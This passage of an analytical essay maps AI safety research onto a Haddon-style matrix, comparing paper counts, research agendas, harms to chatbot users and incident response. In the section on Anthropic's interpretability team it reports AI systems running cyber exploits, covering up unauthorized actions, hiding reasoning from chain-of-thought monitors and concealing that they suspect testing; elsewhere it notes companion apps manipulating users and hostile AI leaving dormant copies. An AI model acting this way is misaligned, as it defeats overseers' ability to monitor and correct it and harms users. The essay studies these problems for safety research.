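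The phases and factors remain usable despite these changes, since a planner can still ask when a measure takes effect and whether it protects the person or alters the model. The entries don't last as well, because a defence that worked on last month's model may fail on this month's, whereas a steering column stays the same for the life of a car. Planners should therefore record the system version used to test each entry and review the matrix after every major update.

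AI developers can also update a released model much faster than car manufacturers in Haddon's time could replace every dangerous steering column. OpenAI replaced the faulty version of GPT-4o for all its users in about a day. Measures that withdraw or repair a model after release may therefore deserve more attention in AI than the equivalent measures did in road safety. They work only while the developer controls the model, so a company can't use them on copies that people have downloaded.

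## Where research effort has gone and whether the division moved it

A filled-in matrix lists possible measures but doesn't show how much research goes into each. Several groups have tried to measure this by counting papers. Their totals differ enormously because the groups search different collections and disagree about what counts as AI safety.

The broadest count is *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET. It estimates that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety came out between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO used a deliberately wide definition and trained a machine learning model to find the articles, but warns that the model sometimes picks the wrong ones. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) is far stricter and covers only papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. It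 found 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, only 215 of them from before 2024.

ETO's count is therefore about 200 times the other for nearly the same years. Most of the gap comes from the size of ETO's collection, since the two counts are 2% and just under 1% of everything searched in each case.

ETO's *AI safety* page shows which countries and institutions publish the most, with Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua leading the universities. It doesn't divide the articles by topic, so it can't help fill in the matrix. Three smaller counts can help a little.

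### Counts by topic and stage

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each paper to a single category. Thirty-one papers were on better use of human feedback in training, 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness and nine on safety evaluations. The remaining 11 were spread across five other categories. Two more categories had no papers: the safety of interactions between AI systems, and ways to limit the damage that a misaligned system can do.

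They corrected an error in their code that had left some papers out of an earlier version. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, checked the part of the data he knew and called it "fairly noisy" in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024). With only 80 papers, a few mistakes could double the size of a small category, but they wouldn't change which two categories were largest.

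In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI research at five companies and six American universities. From 9,439 papers published between January 2020 and March 2025, they used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They divided credit for joint papers among institutions in proportion to each one's number of authors. The companies' safety research concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release. Universities had come to do most of the research on bias.

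Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas, including medicine, misinformation, finance and persuasion, and found matches in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These figures need some care because they are shares of all the generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The keyword lists were also short. The medical list covered hospitals, health insurance and clinicians, so it could miss a paper about patients who ask a chatbot for advice at home. It also caught papers on other subjects, since only about a quarter of its matches counted as safety research.

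Some of the counts are so low that better keywords probably wouldn't change the overall result much. Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, which companies use every day. Six company papers and 16 university papers covered behavioural topics such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

The 2026 conference count has the most detailed topics. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers, identified those about safety, and assigned each to one of 17 topics. Interpretability accounts for 28% of the safety papers and alignment training for 20%. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses, account for about 12 or 13% each. The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears, and the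 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS, one of the three conferences.

### Putting the counts into the matrix

Research done before deployment can belong in any row of the matrix, so a count by stage doesn't show how much research falls in each row. Strauss and colleagues would count a paper on adversarial training as pre-deployment research, although the timing rule puts it in the event row. Their evidence that companies study models mostly before release therefore doesn't show that companies neglect the event row.

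The topics in the conference count are easier to place, and the table below gives one plausible placement for each of the larger ones. Scalable oversight means helping people judge AI outputs that are too hard for them to check alone.

| Topic | Papers | Likeliest place | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Model, any phase | Depends on what people do with the findings |
| Alignment training | 457 | Model, pre-event | Some training teaches models to resist attacks |
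| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Model, event | Little |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Model, pre-event or event | Depends on how developers fix the weaknesses |
| Safeguards | 199 | Model or technical setting, event | A safeguard can be inside the model or around it |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model, pre-event | People could also use it to check a system in operation |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 55 | Laboratories, pre-event | Works only if the developer acts on the result |
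| Monitoring | 53 | Technical setting, event | The same records can help investigators afterwards |
| Nine smaller topics | 159 | Various | Too mixed to place together |

The papers' column placements are much more certain than their row placements. Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming and scalable oversight make up 80% of the papers, and all five mainly concern the model. Eight of the 12 problems from 2021 also went in the model column.

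Assigning papers to rows is largely guesswork. The pre-event row has about 29% of the 2,328 papers if all the interpretability and red-teaming papers go in the event row, and 70% if they go in the pre-event row instead. Someone could use the same data to argue that researchers focus mostly on prevention or that they badly neglect it.

None of the 17 topics is about the people at risk, partly because of the counting method. The count excludes fairness and truthfulness from AI safety, much as *Whose Safety?* does, and a trial of support for distressed chatbot users would probably appear in a medical journal. Delaney and colleagues also excluded research on correcting systems after release and on the setting around them. This was reasonable because they wanted to study how companies develop safe models, but it means the absence of such papers from their 80 is not a finding.

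### When few papers mean that an area needs more

Low paper counts can be misleading. Research on controlling untrusted AI systems accounted for none of the 80 company papers and nine of the 2,328 conference papers. But some research that conference counts miss appears in blog posts and reports, and companies may keep their own methods private so that attackers can't study them. Strauss and colleagues note that Google DeepMind may also be publishing less for competitive reasons.

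Delaney and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking what each company could gain from research, such as a better reputation, help complying with regulation or more useful products. They identified three categories with few or no papers in which they didn't expect companies to become much more interested: interactions between AI systems, systems that are safe by design (for instance, because their behavior has been formally proved), and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately cause to misbehave to test safety methods on them. Control also had no papers, but it isn't one of the three.

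This is a better guide for a charitable funder than the paper counts alone, because it helps the funder avoid paying for work that companies will do anyway. But Delaney and colleagues say a funder choosing a grant should also ask how promising the approach is, whether it has other benefits, whether it could do harm, and whether the funder is well placed to support it.

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues, from the same institute a year later, addresses the first of these questions. A funder would have to match the survey's 20 categories to the 11 in the company study or the 17 in the conference count before comparing its scores with the paper counts. Several of those matches would be as doubtful as the ones in the table above.

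Papers are also only one measure of effort. In Strauss and colleagues' data, universities published more than twice as many generative AI papers as companies, but the companies' papers received about 120,000 citations, compared with 79,000 for the universities' papers. Effort can also be measured by headcount. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* page estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on reverse engineering models, and its *Other interpretability* page estimates 30 to 60 for other interpretability work. Some people appear on both pages, so the figures may overlap.

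### Who adopted the four areas

Teachers and community organizers adopted the four-area division most fully. The ML Safety website defined the areas in almost the same words as the revised abstract of the 2021 paper and listed topics under each. It put honesty under alignment and added "Cooperative AI" to systemic safety. The introductory course and a 2022 NeurIPS workshop used the same areas, and Hendrycks's textbook kept part of the division.

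These uses show that people found the division good for explaining the field. A student who takes the course learns that monitoring exists and may choose to work on it, which would affect research. To detect that effect, someone would have to ask former students about their plans before the course and their work after it, and ideally compare them with similar people who hadn't taken it. Course attendance and website visits don't measure it.

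Other researchers borrowed parts of the scheme. Delaney and colleagues consulted the 2021 paper, which they call "influential", along with six other agendas and taxonomies. Robustness is one of their categories, and their categories for honesty and power-seeking resemble topics on the ML Safety site. But they didn't keep the four main headings, and they excluded systemic safety from their study.

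The evidence from funders is more suggestive. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute set up a grants programme for "systemic AI safety", a name very close to that of the fourth area. The programme put public money into work that most technical agendas had left out. If the institute's staff took the idea from Hendrycks and colleagues, it would be the best example of the division changing what people fund. But they could also have taken it from the older field of system safety, or arrived at it because a government has to think about hospitals and power grids as well as models.

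The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which began in 2023 with support from Open Philanthropy, is weaker evidence that the division moved research effort. It funded research on how to ensure, with high confidence, that systems that learn from data are safe. Safety engineers had pursued that goal for other machines long before 2021, so the programme could have focused on robustness and monitoring without the division.

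The timing of the growth in safety research is also weak evidence that the division caused it. At the three conferences, safety papers made up 0.7% of the total in 2021, 1.0% in 2022 and 1.5% in 2023. The share then jumped to 4.2% in 2024 and reached 8.3% in 2026. Researchers usually need many months to finish and publish a paper, so the jump fits the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 better than the September 2021 paper that set out the division. That paper recommended work on both adversarial robustness, which was already the largest topic in 2020, and interpretability, which overtook it in 2023.

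Systemic safety would be a cleaner test, because earlier agendas included little on it. If research on it had grown unusually fast after 2021, some of that growth could be credited to the division. But none of the counts has a heading for it. There are 26 conference papers under policy and governance and three under biological risk, and a paper on using machine learning to find flaws in ordinary software might not have been counted as AI safety.

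### How later agendas divide the field

Most of the major agendas from 2025 and 2026 use other main headings:

| Agenda | Main headings | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| ML Safety | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | What the work does about hazards |
| Singapore Consensus (2026) | Risk assessment, development, control, societal resilience | Stage, with some resemblance to phases |
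| Google DeepMind's approach to technical AGI safety (2025) | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | How the danger arises |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | How the danger arises |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Type of threat |
| Open Philanthropy's call (2025) | Five clusters, including attacks on AI systems and model transparency | A mixture of methods and problems |

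The Singapore scheme is the closest to Haddon's, now that it includes a category for post-event measures, societal resilience. Its stages still follow the life of the system, which raises the same complication as counting research before and after deployment.

Google DeepMind's scheme begins with the cause, though Baker and Haddon advised against doing so when choosing countermeasures. Its next level down resembles the four areas. Against misalignment, for example, it proposes training the model well and, in case that fails, monitoring the system and restricting what it can access. The first would be alignment in the narrow sense and the second mostly monitoring. An organization deciding which dangers to worry about may need to group them by threat first, and can then use hazard terms to choose among defences.

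The meaning of "systemic" also varies. The International AI Safety Report uses it mainly for broad effects of AI on society, such as effects on jobs, whereas the four-area division uses it for hazards in the setting around AI systems. A funder who totalled the work on "systemic" risk across both documents would be counting different kinds of risk together.

OpenAI's framework is the narrowest because the company uses it to decide which capabilities to test most closely. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared it with the 24 risk categories in *The AI Risk Repository* and found that it prioritizes evaluating risks in three of those categories. To receive priority, a threat must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

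The last of those criteria resembles the ability to cope in the extended risk equation. In this framework, OpenAI gives less priority to harms that people can repair afterward. That is sensible for deciding what might justify delaying a release, but it means the framework does little to encourage research on repair.

Anthropic divides its researchers in yet another way, with separate teams for alignment, interpretability, societal impacts and testing of dangerous capabilities, among others, according to its *Research* page. Its *Alignment* page says the alignment team works on both training and "evaluation and oversight". Hendrycks and Mazeika would put most of the evaluation and oversight work under monitoring. A company may group people by their skills or by who needs to work together, and neither has much to do with which term of the risk equation their work reduces.

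Personal experience also shapes individual researchers' taxonomies. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, written by a postdoctoral researcher, warns that it is probably biased toward research areas familiar to its author. Committees' taxonomies are probably biased in the same way, although their members' biases may partly cancel out.

### Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026

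Interpretability is the largest topic in the conference count, so a change of direction by one of its leading teams could affect a lot of other research. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) explained such a change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Over the previous year, it had moved toward research it expected to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and toward new ways of describing how models think.

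One reason was that another form of monitoring was becoming less dependable. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning out of sight, developers need tools that inspect the models' internal activity directly more than they did before.

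Another reason was that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" when they acted, and interpretability researchers were well placed to find out.

The team also had evidence about which methods were working. Lindsey reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) had described one translation method in May. The method trains two copies of a model. The first turns an activation, a list of numbers that represents part of the model's internal state, into a description in words. The second tries to recreate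 the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recreated numbers are close to the originals, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activation.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which helps in deciding how far to trust test results. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on tools of this kind, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

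The four-area division could hardly have led to this change, because it classes the work as monitoring both before and after. The matrix describes the change better, since it puts catching misbehaviour during use in the event row, finding its root cause in the post-event row, and predicting how training will affect a model in the pre-event row. An analyst with the matrix might have asked a few years earlier who would investigate misbehaving models. Still, the reasons Lindsey gave were a weakening defence, a series of incidents and a method that had started to work. The first is the argument for layers of protection, which doesn't require sorting research into four areas.

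Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team chose problems partly by where its skills gave it an advantage, and it measured progress on tasks it could test on current models. Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, influenced the team because it solved a practical problem. Anthropic's researchers had used interpretability to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from that recognition. Neel Nanda named this research as an influence in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

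Some researchers think the outlook for the older approach is improving. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model. With ordinary design improvements and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and explaining individual neurons is only part of explaining a whole network. If it holds for the largest language models, the two teams may have cut back on work toward full understanding just as it was becoming more achievable. No scheme for sorting research by hazard would have helped them foresee this, because the disagreement is about how neural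 networks work.

### Other explanations for where effort goes

Commercial need explains part of the companies' record. Human feedback was by far the most common topic of their papers, and its best-known method, which began as a safety technique, also makes chatbots more helpful. Interpretability came second with 19 papers. Profit is a harder explanation to apply there, though laws that require companies to explain automated decisions could give the research some commercial value. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive in the founding of all three companies.

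Strauss and colleagues see that motive as a cause of the gaps. They argue that concern about existential risk treats the model itself as the source of danger and draws attention away from ordinary harms after release. They also blame commercial incentives. Both explanations predict high counts in the model column, so the counts can't show which matters more. A better test would be to compare companies that have similar products but whose founders had different views about existential risk.

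Ease of measurement also affects where research effort goes. Early researchers on adversarial robustness set a mathematical limit on changes to an image, which gave them a clear score to improve, and the topic was the largest in safety at the conferences from 2020 to 2022. OpenAI prioritizes a threat in its framework only if the threat is measurable. Strauss and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually cover failures people already know about, because someone has to label every item in advance. Work on an unfamiliar or gradual harm starts without a clear score, and adding a heading to a taxonomy doesn't provide one.

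Charitable funding is important but directly accounts for only a small part of the total. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the conference papers, about 5%, and the next largest charitable funder appears in ten. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organization or funder on the researchers' list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or about 16%. The researchers estimate that they missed around a tenth of the links to organizations, too few to change the conclusion that most of the growth came from people outside the dedicated safety groups. Funders may have influenced some of those people indirectly, by training their colleagues or making the subject respectable.

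Access to models and data is probably the main reason universities study some topics much more than others. An academic can do interpretability research on a small or freely available model. Studying how millions of people use a chatbot requires records that companies hold and have reasons to keep private, including the risk of lawsuits. Outside researchers have mostly had to work from press reports of incidents and a few collections of chat logs.

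Researchers can test this explanation as companies release more data. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* team studies how its chatbot affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships, and in 2026 it published the views of nearly 81,000 users. It has also released a dataset for outside researchers. If lack of access was the main obstacle, independent research on users should grow quickly where such data exist. If it doesn't, weak incentives or a lack of interest is the more likely explanation.

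## People at risk and response after harm: are these cells neglected?

A cell of the matrix may contain few AI safety papers because researchers have overlooked it, because another field does the work under a different name, or because there isn't much worth doing there. The four-area division has no clear place for the column of people and institutions at risk, or for the post-event row. Records of real incidents are a better guide than paper counts to what research would be useful in these cells.

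### Who gets hurt

Tuovinen, in *Death by AI*, searched three public databases for AI incidents in which people died or could have died, and sorted them into five groups:

- Robots account for more than 50 incidents. Well over 30 involved self-driving or partly self-driving cars, and about 15 involved weapons or other military uses.
- Essential services include a gunfire detector that police relied on and a system that ranks patients waiting for a liver transplant.
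- Hazardous guidance includes navigation apps whose directions led people to their deaths.
- Algorithmic recommendations are mostly cases in which social media promoted content that may have contributed to suicides, fatal accidents or terrorist attacks.
- Conversational agents are chatbots that act as companions. This group includes two suicides and a man's attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II.

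These counts are rough. One person did the sorting, many of the robots had no AI, and it was often unclear whether a Tesla's Autopilot was on when the car crashed. The search also misses everything after spring 2025.

Still, the groups show that people need different kinds of protection. A driver can learn the limits of a car's automation, but a patient waiting for a liver may not know that a ranking system exists, and needs someone who can check and overturn its ranking.

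In the assassination attempt and both suicides, the person had reportedly formed an emotional attachment to the chatbot. Three cases can't show that attachment was the cause, but they suggest studying the user as well as the model. Tuovinen also reviewed 84 academic papers on AI, ethics and death. Five were about chatbots that imitate dead people, and only two were about virtual companions. But the search covered only papers that mentioned both ethics and death, so it would have missed most psychological research.

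### Distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. Even at ChatGPT's April 2025 level of 500 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 750,000 people.

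The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people who are already unwell may turn to it for help. OpenAI also warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations could shift the estimates a lot.

People who need help are hard to identify because they are a small share of users. Suppose 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning, and a hypothetical detector classifies 99% of each group correctly. It would catch about 1,485 of the 1,500 but also flag about 9,985 of the others, so only 13% of the people it flagged would show those signs. A company can accept that many false alarms if it responds by showing a helpline number, but probably not if it responds by calling the police.

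OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve ChatGPT's replies, and estimated that replies falling short of its standards became 65 to 80% less common. It also expanded access to crisis helplines and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who may be delusional or manic. Like the clinicians' ratings, these tests assess what the model writes, not whether users feel better, call a helpline or see a doctor.

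### Loneliness, attachment and young people

Having an AI companion is a weak indicator that someone is at risk. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, 33% had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Even if everyone without such a friendship had an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have a close human friend.

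According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some studies link heavy use of AI companions to greater loneliness and dependence, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. Lonely people may also be more likely to seek out a chatbot, so a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show which came first.

Randomized trials address that problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that AI companions are inherently addictive, though it doesn't rule out addiction in a small group of users.

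Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied ordinary ChatGPT use by randomly assigning 625 active users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time with people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

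Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, and only a few percent of all ChatGPT messages concern relationships or personal reflection. Without AI, participants asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to it. The evidence on loneliness is modest (p = 0.03 at the end of the two weeks), but it suggests a harm that tests of individual replies would miss, because a user could end up seeing fewer people even if every reply were accurate and kind.

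Companion chatbots may make people who become attached to them more vulnerable. The same review of companion research describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps answered users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as trying to make them feel guilty. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, also found features that manufacture intimacy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that dependence may make an unsafe reply more damaging, because people give more weight to advice from a trusted confidant.

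The risk equation has separate terms for the hazard and the person's vulnerability, but a manipulative chatbot is a hazard that also makes people more vulnerable to its later mistakes. Removing the manipulative features would therefore reduce both terms, and a funder who counted only the reduced hazard would underestimate the benefit.

The evidence on teenagers is weaker. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses Reddit discussions about teenagers and companion chatbots and finds 53 topics, including emotional dependence and chatbots taking the place of friends. Reddit posts can reveal kinds of harm that researchers hadn't considered, but not how common those harms are. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) calls the evidence on mental health "urgent and underdeveloped" and reports that chatbots' safeguards are inconsistent when researchers send messages about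 adolescents' health crises.

### Research that could make people less vulnerable

To tell whether a measure protects the person or improves the model, we can ask whether its benefit would remain if the person switched to a worse chatbot. The person would lose better crisis replies, but a teenager who had learned to recognize a manipulative goodbye would still have that protection, as would a patient whose doctor routinely asked about chatbot use.

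Researchers would have to test whether such measures work. The seat belt advertisements that Baker and Haddon described show how easily a sensible campaign can fail, and lessons about chatbots could fail in the same way. Some useful studies would be:

- a trial of lessons on manipulative design that measures what students do months later, rather than what they remember;
- a follow-up of people to whom a chatbot gave a helpline number, to find out how many called and whether it helped;
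- a test of whether staff who review an algorithm's decisions catch its serious mistakes;
- an exercise in which a hospital works without its AI systems for a day, to find out which tasks staff can no longer do.

The last two would protect people who never use AI themselves, including most of those in Tuovinen's essential services group.

AI safety researchers have largely neglected this column, but psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers are already studying who becomes attached to chatbots and how. Most of their recent work describes the harm. Of the 2026 studies above, only the one by Zhao and colleagues tested something people could do to protect themselves. A funder who noticed the empty column and paid for another survey of teenagers would probably duplicate existing work. Trials of protective measures look like a better use of the money.

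### What happens after harm

Responding to a harmful AI incident involves noticing the harm, stopping the system or restoring an earlier version, informing the people affected, repairing the damage and investigating the cause. Under the timing rule, the first two usually belong in the event row because the system is still affecting people. But the same staff often handle all five, so it makes sense to consider them together.

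Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, give the broadest picture of how organizations respond. They took 9,705 entries from the same three databases that Tuovinen searched, with one news article for each entry. They used a language model to extract the reported responses and sort those from 6,893 entries under 32 headings.

#### Noticing

All three databases depend on news coverage. Lupo (2023) notes in *Risky Artificial Intelligence* that volunteers submit cases to two of them, and the organizations that run the databases check the submissions. News coverage works for a car crash or a lawsuit, but a person who slowly stops seeing friends is unlikely to appear in a newspaper. To notice gradual harms, researchers need surveys, trials or companies' own records.

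#### Stopping

Organizations restricted or withdrew an AI system in about 20 to 25% of the classified entries, depending on the database. In 2023, for example, a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy until it had fixed several of the problems.

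OpenAI could do this because it controlled the service. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes stopping one component from stopping the whole process it belongs to. Other copies of a model may keep running after one is shut down, and people may already have acted on its output. An organization may also depend on the system too heavily to turn it off.

*SoK* (2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, therefore calls for ways to continue by hand or with reduced service, and for preserving evidence. Before restoring an old version, staff should save the faulty one and its records, or nobody may be able to find out what went wrong.

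#### Informing

Governments have begun to require reports from companies that develop the most powerful models. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe three sets of rules:

| Rules | Status | Deadlines for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, other deadlines for other harms |
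| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | 72 hours for safety incidents |

These rules are for developers, so they wouldn't require a report from a hospital that uses someone else's model. They also direct information to public authorities, but a customer whose records have leaked needs to be told too, as does a user who made a major decision on a faulty chatbot's advice. Research could help companies work out which users to contact and how to warn them without causing more distress.

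#### Repairing

Financial and commercial responses, including compensation, appear in 13 to 16% of the classified entries. In one case, Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a refund policy. Compensation can fully repair a financial loss like this, but it can't undo a leak of medical records.

About 14% of the entries mention training or support. This heading covers counselling for victims but also staff changes, such as the safety specialists that Character.AI said it had hired after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. So direct help for people who have been hurt must be less common than the figure suggests, at least in news reports.

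#### Investigating

Investigations are the most common response, mentioned in about a third of the entries. Popchanovska and colleagues recorded what the articles reported and didn't check whether the investigations took place or prevented anything. They also point out that companies make many repairs without announcing them. Their figures cover only publicly reported responses, so the figures can't prove that victims rarely receive help.

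Their work also includes a consistency test, which a useful taxonomy needs. Two people independently sorted 300 entries. Their agreement was well above chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.76), but they chose exactly the same set of headings for only 27% of entries. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the four-area division.

### Preparing for emergencies

A large emergency leaves no time to invent a response. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers what to do if an AI system is operating outside human control, and distinguishes accidents from cases where the system works against people.

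For accidents, such as automated systems that interact too fast for anyone to supervise, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like the ones that halt stock trading. A hostile system would require gradually stronger measures, from isolating it to shutting down networks and eventually power supplies. Before restoring anything, responders would have to make sure the system hadn't left dormant copies of itself. Recovery would then depend on how well food, medicine and electricity supplies had survived both the AI system and the attempt to stop it.

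According to Gruetzemacher, work on loss of control still focuses almost entirely on prevention, and most of the research directly relevant to response appeared within the past year. It includes plans from the research organization RAND and the safety lab Apollo Research. Research on response is therefore small but growing, often under the name of emergency preparedness. It partly overlaps with Casper and Mindermann's new area of societal resilience.

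China already has a scheme that resembles Haddon's rows. Its emergency law, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, has four phases: preparing for an emergency, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless concentrate on the first two phases. They say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. The choice is reasonable, but it shows that researchers can use a scheme with a clear place for recovery and still focus on prevention.

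*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives a more practical way to find gaps in preparedness. Its criteria include whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have practised with AI scenarios since 2024, and whether anyone reviews incidents afterwards. These are easier to check than a claim that an organization is "resilient", though an agency could meet all three and still respond badly.

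### The argument from irreversible harm

The best reason to keep the post-event row small is Hendrycks and Mazeika's point that people may be unable to recover once they lose control of a strong AI. Someone who accepts this and cares far more about preventing such a catastrophe than about preventing ordinary harm should spend very little on recovery. The argument requires only that nothing people do afterwards will help, so it doesn't depend on their claim that the extended risk equation makes the risk limitless.

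#### Ordinary harms

One reply is that society has recovered from every AI incident so far. Companies have paid refunds, withdrawn models and restored services, and better methods could make these responses faster and fairer. Even when someone dies, as some people in Tuovinen's survey did, their family may still need support and other users need the fault fixed.

This is a good reason for a government or a company to pay for response, since both are responsible for ordinary harms. It is a much weaker reason for a funder whose only aim is to prevent human extinction. A history of recoverable incidents is also weak evidence about what would happen with a much more powerful system.

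#### Disasters with several stages

A catastrophe may not be permanent from the start. Sienicki and Sienicki express this with a formula that, in simpler notation, is:

Permanent risk = *p* × (1 − *q*) + *g*

Here *p* is the probability that AI causes a civilization-scale catastrophe, *q* is the probability that humanity then avoids extinction or any other permanent loss, and *g* is the probability of permanent loss without such a catastrophe. For example, people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back.

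Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 2%, *q* is 75% and *g* is 0.1%. The permanent risk is then 0.02 × 0.25 + 0.001, or 0.6%. Halving the probability of catastrophe reduces this to 0.35%. Raising *q* from 75% to 87.5% has the same effect, so on this measure a funder should choose whichever is cheaper. But prevention also averts terrible disasters from which humanity would have recovered.

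If *q* is zero and nothing can raise it, research on response is worthless for this purpose, as the argument from irreversible harm implies. The disagreement is therefore largely about how big *q* is, which no one can estimate from experience, and whether research can change it.

Gruetzemacher believes that people could turn some "impossible" recoveries into "extremely costly" ones by preparing for them. Power plants could have physical shutdown controls that no software can override, and autonomous machines could require authorization from hardware that people control. These proposals are more specific than a general hope of recovery, but nobody can test them against an AI system much more capable than any that exists.

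They also support work in a different row of the matrix. A shutdown control takes effect while the AI system is still causing harm, so it belongs in the event row under the timing rule. For the most extreme risks, this reply therefore supports containment more than repair afterwards.

Emergency planning only partly addresses gradual loss of control, since there may be no moment when a plan takes effect. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can keep the legal right to turn a system off after losing the skills and alternatives they would need to do without it. Regular practice at working without AI could help preserve that ability.

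#### Learning from the first event

Investigations can prevent later harm, which makes them partly pre-event work. In an aviation example from Lupo, the International Civil Aviation Organization drew on analyses of past incidents to set language standards for pilots and air traffic controllers, with a deadline of March 2011. Engineers could have improved aircraft for years without solving the language problem.

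Aviation investigators can study many similar flights and have a strong tradition of sharing what they find. AI models change every few months, so a lesson about one model's fault may soon be outdated. Lessons about organizations probably last longer, since a company could overrule its testers before releasing any model, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update. Lupo also warns that disputes over blame can distort the evidence, which may be why the EU code states that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

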